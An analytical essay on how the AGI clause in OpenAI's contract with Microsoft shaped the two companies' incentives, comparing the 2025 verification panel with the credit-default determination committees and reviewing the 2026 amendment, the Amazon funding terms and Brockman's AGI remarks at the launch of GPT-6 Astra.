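OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from finding that it had achieved AGI. It could then have kept its most valuable system to itself, or licensed it to one of Microsoft's competitors for a new fee. Even without such a finding, it could have asked Microsoft for better terms in exchange for giving up the power to make one.

Microsoft was at risk because it had come to depend heavily on OpenAI. Nadella testified that investing was a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. He said the company was outsourcing much of its core technology. GeekWire also reports an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company.

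The ban on building AGI made Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI worse. A customer who may lose a supplier usually looks for a second one or learns to make the product. Microsoft could do some of this with ordinary AI models, but the contract ruled it out for AGI, the one kind of system that OpenAI could withhold.

Microsoft obtained some protection. The three deals gave it the right to take part in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected its business with the technology, and to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that this would later become one Microsoft employee for every ten at OpenAI. These employees could have reduced OpenAI's advantage in knowing its own systems best. For example, if OpenAI had claimed that a new model could do most paid work, Microsoft could have asked them whether they had seen it fail.

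Microsoft also had some influence over who sat on the board that would make the finding. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him five days later, after Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had rejected some proposed replacements and approved others. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later joined the board.

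Microsoft had a say in choosing the people who could end its licence, but it would be going too far to say that it picked a board that would never find AGI. Nadella said he objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. Molo's side argued that Nadella's choices replaced experts in AI safety and governance with people who would look after Microsoft's financial interests. Nadella replied that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he saw the problem as one of competent management. Such a board would probably have relied even more on OpenAI's staff to tell it whether a system was AGI.

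OpenAI also had reasons not to declare that it had reached AGI. It trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and a declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit with Microsoft, which clearly had the legal right to sue as a party to the contract. The case could also have scared off other investors, who would not have known for years how much of OpenAI's technology Microsoft was entitled to use.

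### The "Five Levels" paper

In 2024, a group at OpenAI wrote "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a paper that might have made an early AGI finding harder to defend. OpenAI never published it. Wired saw a version from that September and described it in June 2025.

The paper gave no single definition of AGI, because its authors thought the term was too vague and all-or-nothing. Instead, it sorted AI systems into five levels of increasing ability. It placed most of OpenAI's models at Level 1, for systems that use language fluently and handle a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Some models were approaching Level 2, for systems that can do tasks that might take a trained expert an hour.

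People who spoke to Wired thought that such specific statements about AI's capabilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and so weaken its position in the talks with Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI had published the paper at the end of 2024 and its board had decided the following summer that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the paper in court and asked how OpenAI's models had gone from beginner's work to outperforming humans at most valuable work in less than a year.

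The paper's reason for not defining AGI could have been just as awkward. OpenAI's contract depended on a yes-or-no answer to whether it had built AGI, but its own staff were arguing that the term didn't suit such answers.

OpenAI told Wired that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages of AI and the terms for them, and that the document was not a scientific research paper. It denied holding the ideas back to protect its partnership with Microsoft. Companies drop unfinished papers for many reasons, and Wired's sources were anonymous, so the motive remains uncertain. The sources' reasoning about the paper's effect is sound either way.

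Leaving the paper unpublished may not have protected OpenAI much. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and Musk's lawyers obtained private notes Brockman wrote in 2017. Microsoft could probably have obtained a draft about AGI in the same way.

A published scale might even have helped OpenAI in the long run. If it had described the highest levels in enough detail to test for, and a later system had reached them, Microsoft would have found it hard to argue that OpenAI had invented a standard to suit its system. A *prespecified test*, with a measurement and pass mark fixed before the system to be judged exists, therefore helps a company that expects to have a strong case. A company that mainly wants to keep the threat of a finding available does better with a vague definition, because its partner can't be sure when a finding would be unjustified.

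### The 2025 talks

To prepare for a possible sale of shares to the public, OpenAI wanted by 2025 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public mission as well as profit. Microsoft could veto the change. The Decoder, summarising a report in The Information, writes that Microsoft withheld its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI was also rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* calls the negotiations "acrimonious" and says Microsoft was fighting hard to keep its access.

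One of Wired's sources said that Microsoft didn't believe OpenAI would reach AGI before the partnership ended in 2030. Another called the clause OpenAI's ultimate leverage. Both could have been right, because Microsoft's licence depended on a finding by OpenAI's board, and the board could declare AGI even if OpenAI hadn't reached it. Microsoft could have thought AGI was decades away and still wanted the clause removed.

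The possibility of a finding can be worth money to OpenAI even if it never makes one. Suppose losing access would cost Microsoft 100, and Microsoft sees a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI will make a finding and win in court. Microsoft should then be willing to pay up to 10 to remove the clause. Suppose a successful finding would be worth only 60 to OpenAI, because it would damage relations with its main supplier of computing. At the same odds, OpenAI should accept anything above 6 to give up the clause. A price of 8 would leave both companies better off.

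The deal becomes harder to reach if the two sides disagree about the odds. If OpenAI thinks it has a one-in-four chance of making a finding and winning, it will want at least 15 for the clause, but Microsoft will still pay no more than 10. Altman was publicly more optimistic about AGI than Microsoft, which may have been one reason the talks dragged on. He could also have exaggerated his optimism to get a better price.

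OpenAI considered invoking the clause over an AI coding agent, a system that writes software with little supervision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Wired. That would have been a weak case under the contract's definition. Programming is well paid, but it is a small part of all paid work, and a system that outperformed every programmer would still be far from outperforming humans at "most" of it. OpenAI might have argued that a system that could write any software could soon automate other work too, but the definition covers only what the system itself does better than humans.

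OpenAI made no declaration during the talks. Its incentive to declare early evidently did not outweigh the likely drawbacks. OpenAI's systems may have been too far from AGI for a finding to survive in court, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to attack a company whose approval it needed. It also had a bargaining reason to wait, which the cut-off model leaves out. OpenAI could use the threat of a finding only until it made one, and if Microsoft then defeated the finding in court, OpenAI would have lost the threat without gaining exclusive use of its technology.

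Microsoft's behaviour is better evidence that the clause mattered. Microsoft was ready to delay a reorganisation that would also benefit it as a shareholder, to remove a provision its executives had accepted with little scrutiny in 2019. But the two companies disagreed about other things too. Futurism reports that Microsoft wanted a bigger stake in the reorganised company. OpenAI wanted to keep Microsoft from gaining rights to the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that competed with Microsoft's products.

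OpenAI and Microsoft signed a nonbinding memorandum in September 2025 and a full agreement the next month. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that Microsoft supported the reorganisation. The clause survived, but OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that AGI had been reached, because an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft also gained rights to post-AGI technology that its earlier contracts had withheld.

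Microsoft's profit limits were also removed. It received about 27 percent of the new company, and OpenAI's nonprofit received 26 percent. At the $852 billion valuation that Luciano-Adams gives for May 2026, a 27 percent stake would be worth about $230 billion, two and a half times the old $92 billion limit. Because the companies settled the stake, the limits and the clause in one agreement, there is no way to tell how much the clause affected what Microsoft received or what OpenAI gave up.

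## The expert panel of October 2025, compared with the panel that rules on credit defaults

Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an "independent expert panel" had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an *outside panel*, meaning that its members would not be OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* noted that the joint announcement devoted a single sentence to the panel. Six months after the agreement, the companies removed the AGI clause, and the panel is not known to have issued a ruling.

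### What still depended on a finding

The agreement also reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI reached AGI. The terms OpenAI announced set a different end point for each of Microsoft's rights.

| Microsoft's right or restriction | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI | End of 2032, with or without AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Verified AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first |
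| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Verified AGI |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including sole hosting (on Microsoft's Azure cloud) of the service that lets other companies build on its models | AGI |
| A limit on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Declaration of AGI |

The first row mattered most to Microsoft. Even after a verified finding, it could have kept selling Copilot with OpenAI's newest models until the end of 2032. Its rights to post-AGI models came with "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies didn't define, so OpenAI might still have found grounds to withhold a dangerous system.

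A finding of AGI could still have hurt Microsoft considerably. The research methods in the second row included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. On a plain reading, once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have kept its best system from Microsoft by never selling it. Microsoft would have lost four years of access if the panel had verified AGI in January 2027, and none if it had done so after 2030.

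Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which would have offset part of the loss if the revenue share had ended. For every $100 that OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft's stake would have gained roughly $27 in value, leaving Microsoft about $73 worse off.

The cut-off model helps separate the effect of lower stakes from that of the panel. In the earlier example, with a net gain of 8 and a penalty of 10, OpenAI declared at a 20 percent chance of AGI. If the new terms cut the net gain to 2 and left the penalty unchanged, the cut-off would rise to 80 percent even with OpenAI's board still in charge. Replacing the board with an infallible panel would then raise it only to 83 percent.

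But the penalty would probably have fallen too, because Microsoft would have had less to sue over. If it fell in proportion, to 2.5, the cut-off would stay at 20 percent without a panel and rise to 56 percent with one. Lower stakes by themselves therefore discourage early declaration only if the company fears something besides a lawsuit, such as embarrassment.

The last row of the table depends on a declaration of AGI rather than its verification. If the contract used the same wording as the announcement, OpenAI would have lifted the limit on Microsoft's computing by declaring AGI, even if the panel then disagreed. That might have slightly deterred OpenAI from declaring early, although the limit was well above the size of the systems used to train leading models in 2025.

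### What the companies left out

The companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they had no shared definition. The announcement also left out who would appoint and pay the experts, how sure they had to be, what access they would get to OpenAI's systems, how long they could take, and whether the losing side could appeal. The unpublished contract may have covered some of this.

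Any of these details could have decided a case. Experts who thought it 60 percent likely that a system was AGI would have verified the declaration under a "more likely than not" standard, but probably not under one that required clear proof. If each company had appointed one expert and those two had chosen a third, the third would often have had the deciding vote. Because the revenue share ran until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would have gained from every month of delay.

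On the published terms, the panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI but could not act if OpenAI made no declaration. This hardly mattered for the revenue share, since staying silent cost OpenAI money and suited Microsoft. It mattered more for the computing limit, because Microsoft would have wanted a declaration if it had wanted to build a very large system with OpenAI's technology, and it had no way to ask the panel for one. People who hoped to hold OpenAI to its charter's promise to use AGI for the benefit of all had no way to ask for one either.

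### How the credit committees work

Traders in credit default swaps have used panels to settle a similar question since 2009. In a credit default swap, a seller takes a fee and agrees to pay the buyer if a named borrower defaults or suffers a similar listed event. If the borrower's debt then trades at 30 cents on the dollar, the seller of a $10 million contract pays $7 million.

Before 2009, each buyer of default protection had to send its seller a notice with public evidence of the default, and the seller could dispute it. Many firms had bought protection on a borrower from one firm and sold it to another, so a single dispute could hold up a chain of payments. The industry therefore set up Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, whose rulings bind everyone who trades on the standard terms. The fullest account is *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations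 Committees* (2024), a review that the law firm Linklaters wrote for the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

Each of the five committees covers a region. A full committee has ten dealers (mostly large banks) and five investment firms, according to ISDA (2016). Dealers qualify mainly by how much they trade. Fewer firms now want to serve, and by April 2024 most committees had only nine dealers and three investment firms.

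A ruling that a default or similar event has occurred needs 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15 on a full committee. ISDA (2012) presents this threshold as a safeguard against domination by either buyers or sellers. If neither answer gets 80 percent, the question goes to three independent experts, who hear written and oral arguments and must decide by a deadline. If they miss it, new experts replace them. The committees had used this procedure four times by 2024. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes one referral, over whether government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco had triggered its credit default swaps.

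A minority on a committee can therefore delay a decision but can't get the outcome it wants just by blocking one. An AGI panel without a second stage could easily lack this protection. If a panel of three experts needed an 80 percent majority, all three would have to agree, and one doubter could prolong Microsoft's revenue share indefinitely.

The committees publish how each firm voted, but they have been less open about why. In October 2025 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025), which oversees their rules, voted to start work on requiring them to give adequate reasons. A draft from the following March, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), provides for a statement of the "key factors" behind each ruling. The statement would omit dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously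 agreed to include them. The committees could skip the statement when the answer was obvious or followed an earlier ruling they had already explained.

### Noble Group and Credit Suisse

A committee can also fail to give an answer. In August 2017, the committee for Asia outside Japan dismissed a question about whether a default event had occurred at Noble Group, a commodities trader. A dismissal doesn't mean that no default has happened, so it binds nobody. Buyers could again send notices to their sellers, who could refuse to pay, which the committees existed to prevent. The committee then had to consider whether such notices would be valid. Part of the difficulty was proving from public documents that a guarantee met the contract's definition.

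Linklaters proposed a third verdict of "not proven" for such cases. It would stop buyers from claiming payment on the existing evidence but let anyone return with more. An AGI panel would need something similar, since experts could easily find that OpenAI's evidence didn't settle whether a system outperformed humans at most valuable work. Microsoft would have kept its rights after either a "no" or a "not proven", but OpenAI would have known only from a "not proven" that further tests of the same system might be enough.

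In May 2023 a trader asked whether the Swiss bank Credit Suisse had suffered a "bankruptcy" event. The contract's definition of bankruptcy includes being insolvent or unable to pay debts. The trader didn't have to identify the facts that met this definition, so the committee had to search more than a thousand pages of supporting material for anything relevant. Linklaters recommended a checklist that would require the person asking to cite a document and page for each part of the definition.

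The same checklist would suit a declaration of AGI. OpenAI would have to cite specific evidence that its system was highly autonomous, that it outperformed humans, and that it did so at *most* economically valuable work. Before the panel started reading the evidence, OpenAI would also have to say what share of work it was counting and how it measured that share.

### Members with money at stake

The committees' members often hold swaps on the borrower they are judging. In its review for ISDA, Linklaters quotes the legal scholar Dan Awrey, who warned that dealers might "vote their book", meaning choose the answer that made money on their own contracts. If a bank had sold $500 million more protection on a borrower than it had bought, a finding of default could cost it up to $500 million.

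Since 2016, member firms have had to keep written policies on conflicts of interest, and in practice lawyers attend the meetings instead of traders. But the rules allow those lawyers to know what their firm stands to gain or lose, and allow traders to argue for a particular vote. Several firms told Linklaters that they were stricter than the rules require, although outsiders can't check this. One regulator pointed out that banks had conflict policies when they submitted figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and that those policies had not prevented manipulation. Committee members can't step aside because of a conflict, whereas the independent experts can.

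Linklaters did not accuse anyone of voting corruptly, and ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of any ruling. The people it consulted broadly thought the committees reached the right answers, but nine of the organisations they represented were committee members. Linklaters still judged conflicts of interest to be the greatest risk in the system, because one serious breach could destroy the market's trust. Some members were already reluctant to cast a minority vote because earlier dissenters had been accused of self-interest.

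Linklaters suggested adding independent members to the committees, ideally three, so that they could block a ruling. But on a committee of nine dealers, three investment firms and three independents, the other 12 members would have exactly the 80 percent of votes needed for a ruling, so the independents would need one more vote to block it. A consultation by ISDA (2024) found broad support for up to three independents, though a significant minority objected to some of the wider proposals.

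*Strengthening DC Governance*, by ISDA's chief executive (O'Malia, 2025), describes the new governance committee, which can change the rules but may not take part in rulings. On 15 October 2025, 13 days before the Microsoft–OpenAI announcement, that committee voted to work towards a process that would "generally remove market participant decision making". In June 2026, the governance committee and ISDA chose S&P Global Market Intelligence to administer the committees that rule on defaults. ISDA (2026) still described a decision-making body without market participants as a goal.

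The choice of S&P Global shows how hard it is to find a complete outsider. S&P Global has a seat on the governance committee, although the plan was to keep infrastructure firms, presumably including S&P, out of the group that wrote the selection criteria. Outsiders are also hard to find in AI, because many of the people best able to judge an advanced system work for an AI company, advise one or own shares in one. Even an expert who has never worked for OpenAI or Microsoft could have a stake in a competitor.

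A partial remedy is to choose the experts before there is anything to judge. The credit committees' rules provide for a standing pool from which to draw the three experts. If OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a pool in October 2025, neither could have picked experts later for their views on a particular system. The companies could also have paid the experts from a joint fund and promised to cover their legal costs. Some committee members told Linklaters they worried about lawsuits, and an AGI panel's ruling could have cost the losing side billions of dollars.

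Some of the people Linklaters consulted feared that independent members without specialist knowledge would be "bamboozled" by insiders. Linklaters thought a retired judge could cope if briefed on the arguments on each side. An AGI panel would need someone well informed enough to argue against OpenAI's staff, perhaps one of the employees Microsoft could place on the panel.

### Who can ask, and what counts as evidence

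Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), anyone with a credit default swap on the standard terms can ask for a ruling, anonymously if they wish. At least one voting member must agree to hear the question, or two if it is anonymous. The 2026 draft would make acceptance automatic for questions about many widely traded borrowers. A seller who doesn't want to pay therefore can't prevent a ruling by staying silent.

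OpenAI and Microsoft could have copied this by letting either company put the question to the panel. They could also have let others do so, such as the OpenAI Foundation or a group of outside researchers, which would have addressed silence about AGI as well as early declaration. The danger is misuse. One person told Linklaters that even a weak claim of default can move prices, so a trader might make one to profit from the reaction. Somebody who had bet against Microsoft's shares could likewise claim that OpenAI was hiding AGI.

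The credit committees screen out some weak claims by requiring public evidence. They accept two published sources, or some documents from the borrower, a court or a regulator, provided these can be made public. But a borrower can default without anyone being able to prove it from admissible documents. In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the committees to draft a procedure for receiving confidential information. At an earlier meeting its members had discussed limiting this to debt documents, and perhaps letting only lawyers read them.

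Public test scores might justify opening a case on AGI, but from the start the panel would also need confidential evidence that only OpenAI has, including its unreleased systems, training data and records of failures. The panel could publish the tasks and scores without revealing how the system worked, so outsiders could question the choice of tasks even if they couldn't repeat the tests.

Each side should also see what the other submits. Some committee members read arguments that traders send them privately, while others refuse to. Linklaters thought it unfair to hear one side without giving others a chance to reply, and proposed that the committees either publish all such arguments or accept none. OpenAI would have had many chances to brief an AGI panel informally, because the experts would have depended on its staff to run the system.

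### Speed and earlier rulings

The committees received 142 questions in the five years before Linklaters' review. They answered about 20 percent within a week and 57 percent within 30 days, though some took months. An AGI panel would probably be slower. Legg suggests taking a month or two to search a system for failures, which is already longer than most credit rulings took, and the experts would then have to debate the definition.

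A slow ruling does less damage if the contract doesn't reward delay. A swap pays out only if the default happened no more than 60 days before somebody validly asked the committee about it. Time spent deliberating doesn't count toward the 60 days, so a seller gains nothing under this rule from a long deliberation. Microsoft and OpenAI could have used the date of the AGI declaration in a similar way. OpenAI would have kept paying the revenue share while the panel worked, and Microsoft would have refunded those payments if the panel verified AGI.

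Committee members aren't bound by earlier rulings but tend to follow them, which makes outcomes easier to predict and may also make members more honest. A bank that stretches the definition of default to win today could lose under the same reading next year, when it has sold protection instead of buying it. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had no such reason to hold back, because a single "yes" would have settled the question permanently.

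A "no", however, would have let OpenAI try again with its next model. Suppose a panel had a 10 percent chance of verifying a system that wasn't AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI five times without having reached it, and the panel's errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" would be 41 percent. Publishing the panel's reasons would help, because a later panel could ask what had changed since the last refusal. The contract could also set a minimum wait between declarations.

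### Why AGI is harder to judge than default

The main objection to this comparison is that default has a fairly settled meaning, while AGI has no standard list of events that count as reaching it. The standard credit default contract lists the events that count and defines them at length, so a committee usually has to apply a rule to facts. A bankruptcy filing, for example, is a public document with a known date.

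In its advice, Linklaters opposed letting the committees consider "market expectations" or "how the product is supposed to work", because such vague standards would make rulings unpredictable and hard to justify. An AGI panel with only the charter's one-line definition would have had to make judgements of this kind, such as whether to measure work by pay or by headcount.

It is not always clear whether a borrower has defaulted, either. In April 2026, a member of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) argued that recent cases, including one involving the packaging company Ardagh, had shown "substantial complexity and uncertainty" in the rules for restructured debt. According to GlobalCapital, it is almost impossible to write definitions that anticipate every new law or government rescue. The industry is still revising its rules after more than 15 years of rulings.

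These disputes are mostly about unusual cases, though, and everyone agrees that a company which stops paying its lenders and files for bankruptcy has defaulted. People don't agree on whether even the most capable AI systems they have used count as AGI. The credit committees are a good model for appointing experts, hearing both sides and setting deadlines, but they can't supply a definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to write one themselves, or openly give the panel the power to write it.

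## OpenAI in 2026: the clause is removed and its president says AGI has arrived

At the start of 2026, OpenAI could still have ended its payments to Microsoft if the expert panel had verified that OpenAI had built AGI. By September those payments no longer depended on AGI, and OpenAI's president was telling reporters he thought AGI had arrived.

### From February to April

On 27 February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. Up to $50 billion would come from Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said the new deals changed nothing in the Microsoft partnership. The contract kept its definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it.

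OpenAI's existing terms with Microsoft limited what it could do with Amazon. "Stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, where nothing carries over from one request to the next, had to run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, even if they came through Amazon. Microsoft also took a share of what OpenAI earned through other cloud providers.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms.

| Term | Before 27 April | After 27 April |
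|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until the end of 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until the end of 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same share until the end of 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Clouds that can host OpenAI's products | Only Azure for stateless requests | Any, though products normally come to Azure first |

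Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies didn't publish the size of the cap. Quartz (2026) repeats CNBC's figure of 20 percent for OpenAI's revenue share, which CNBC got from a source with knowledge of the deal.

In April, OpenAI got Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights without any finding of AGI. In exchange, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by convincing the panel that it had reached AGI.

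The value of this trade to OpenAI depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, so it pays Microsoft $10 billion a year. If the panel would have verified AGI at the start of 2028, OpenAI gave up three years of savings, or $30 billion. If the panel would have taken until the start of 2034, OpenAI saved $30 billion, because its payments now stop at the end of 2030. The cap can only improve these results for OpenAI. A company that was sure of convincing the panel soon would have wanted a high price for giving up this right, though OpenAI may have been more confident in its technology than confident that it could convince the panel.

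Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and any payments after 2030. In return, it got payments that an AGI finding could not end early, and it stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. AP's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* leads with that last change. Microsoft also benefits from whatever OpenAI earns on Amazon's cloud, because it owns a stake in OpenAI.

Quartz writes that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. Under the October terms, the panel would have decided this, though Microsoft would certainly have argued its side. Prospective buyers of OpenAI's shares also no longer have to guess how the panel would rule.

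The April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, an access that could have ended early if AGI had been verified. AGI could therefore still matter to that part of the contract, although Brockman's remarks in September suggest that it doesn't.

### Amazon's second payment

Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares by 31 March and another $35 billion later, according to GeekWire's account of filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Amazon could make the second purchase at any time, and would have to make it if either of two events occurred.

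The first was a move by OpenAI towards an initial public offering. After filing confidentially for one, OpenAI could notify Amazon, which would then have at least four weeks to pay. The second was a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would give Amazon only five business days to pay. The public version of the filing blacks out what that event was.

The Verge and others speculated that it was AGI. On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. Altman may well have meant that, but he ruled out only deals that stop at AGI, like Microsoft's, and not a payment that falls due at AGI.

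The filing doesn't show whether the milestone was AGI either. It shows that a milestone existed and how fast Amazon would have had to pay, but the conditions for the purchase and the events that could cancel it are blacked out. The milestone could just as easily have been a revenue target or the completion of a data centre. The main reason to suspect it was AGI is that OpenAI had signed a contract with an AGI clause before.

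Amazon had paid in full by 31 July. That doesn't identify the milestone, since Amazon was free to pay early.

If the milestone was AGI and OpenAI could decide for itself that it had reached it, the term would have rewarded an early declaration. The reward would have been smaller than $35 billion because OpenAI had to hand over shares in exchange. The second purchase was for exactly $34,999,999,447.98, according to GeekWire, because the share price didn't divide evenly into $35 billion. So the two companies had apparently fixed the share price in advance.

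A fixed price would have given OpenAI the most reason to use the clause when it was doing badly. If its shares had lost 20 percent of their value, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth $28 billion, a gain of $7 billion for OpenAI. If the shares had risen, OpenAI could have sold them to another buyer for more, so it would have had little reason to hurry to use the clause.

The threat of a lawsuit might not have deterred OpenAI from falsely declaring AGI. The agreement limited damages to the unfunded part of the commitment, which was at most $35 billion. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of paying the full amount, the expected penalty would have been $3.5 billion, half of what it stood to gain. On those odds, it could have expected to profit from declaring AGI even if it knew it had not built it.

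The deadline would have strengthened OpenAI's incentive to claim AGI before reaching it. Amazon's commitment was due to expire on 31 December 2028, so if OpenAI had expected to reach AGI in the spring of 2029, it would have lost the money by waiting until the claim was true.

Five business days would also have left Amazon no time to check the finding, so it would have had to pay before disputing it. The companies could have avoided this by having Amazon pay into escrow, with the money released only after an outside panel verified the finding. The IPO trigger needed no such arrangement, because nobody can seriously dispute whether a company has filed for an IPO.

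### What Brockman said in September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and reports of the press briefing differed on how much Brockman had claimed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the softest version, in which he calls it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to consider Astra the first AGI model if one wants to. The Next Web, relaying the Washington Post, reported that he had told reporters Astra qualified as AGI. It quoted him saying "I think we're there", but also leaving readers to decide for themselves.

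Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI* has the fullest account of the exchange. Brockman predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. A reporter then asked whether he believed OpenAI had already reached AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that he stopped short of declaring it on OpenAI's behalf. He said at that point that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

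These versions are consistent if Brockman was answering different questions. He thought it reasonable for others to say that the AGI era had begun, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he made no formal declaration for the company. Some coverage blurred the distinction between his personal view and the company's position. For instance, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributes to OpenAI itself the view that Astra probably marks the start of AGI.

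Brockman gave a longer explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is weaker than his answer at the briefing because it allows that the next model might be the first to cross that threshold.

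Altman had sounded much less interested in the subject. Information Age reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, which AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* places only days before the launch. He said that declaring AGI wouldn't matter, but also that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and Brockman seem to have disagreed more about whether the label was worth using than about the technology.

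### Did the end of the clause free the claim?

Brockman may have been able to say AGI had arrived only because nothing depended on it any more. His answer to a reporter who asked about a formal declaration supports this idea, since he brought up the contract. Siegler argues that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without consequence.

The cut-off model suggests how this could work. Suppose that OpenAI gains 1 in publicity from an informal AGI claim and faces no penalty for silence. While the clause was in force, such a claim could have started a dispute with Microsoft over whether OpenAI had declared AGI. If the expected penalty for a wrong claim was 10, Brockman should have spoken only when at least 90 percent sure. If removing the clause cut the penalty to 2, the cut-off fell to 50 percent.

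A *formal* declaration, however, became less attractive. With no gain from the contract and no penalty for silence, the cut-off for a formal finding is at least 100 percent, so making one is never in the company's interest. The president gave a personal opinion and the board made no finding, which is roughly what the model predicts.

The timing fits less well, because if only the contract had held Brockman back, he could have made the claim in May. Yet TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, an undated item from coverage of the Musk trial, quotes him as saying that AI models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". The trial was still running in May, so he probably said this within a few weeks of the April amendment. He may have been more cautious at a trial than he would be at a product launch.

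Astra's main new ability was operating a computer as a person does, with the screen, keyboard and mouse. Brockman told Stratechery that this made it "almost this universal connector", able to use software that earlier models couldn't reach. Astra therefore partly supplied what he had said was missing. This is the best evidence that he changed his mind because of the model, since he had described the gap months before OpenAI released Astra.

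Aidan Clark, who leads training research at OpenAI, said that Astra was the company's largest training run. He said that on OpenAI's internal tests, Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on earlier models. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 7.8 percent, while Astra scored more than 60 percent even with the standard software.

But the results don't clearly show that Astra has reached AGI. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent and Sol 65.7 percent, although Astra took about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75. In August, the chipmaker Nvidia had reached 100 percent on the public part of ARC-AGI-3 by adding memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored only about 30 percent by itself. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote in OpenAI's launch post that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test,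 but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI also left out the result that would have been most relevant to its charter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials didn't include a score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of performance at economically valuable work. Milgrom's buyers would assume that the score was disappointing, but OpenAI may not have finished the test or may no longer have found it useful. Whatever the reason, a claim to have met the charter's definition needed evidence of this kind.

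Brockman probably chose his phrasing partly for publicity. Fried notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced model updates in the same week, and "Welcome to the AGI era" appeared in several headlines. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have built its written campaign around the phrase. Stratechery's interviewer described the announcement post as "very matter of fact" and full of practical uses, unlike competitors' announcements.

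OpenAI was preparing for an IPO, which would have given it a larger financial reason to talk about AGI. Walsh told Information Age that the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money successfully. His comment was about OpenAI's incentives and is not evidence of what Brockman had in mind. The Amazon investment can't have been the reason for Brockman's statement, because Amazon had finished paying five weeks earlier.

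Altman dismissed the term AGI in the same period in which Brockman embraced it, although both men worked for the same company under the same contract and with the same IPO ahead. The end of the clause probably made both remarks safer, but it can't explain why they differed. Astra better explains Brockman's claim, and the amendment helps to explain why he could make it so casually.

### What a loose claim could cost in a share sale

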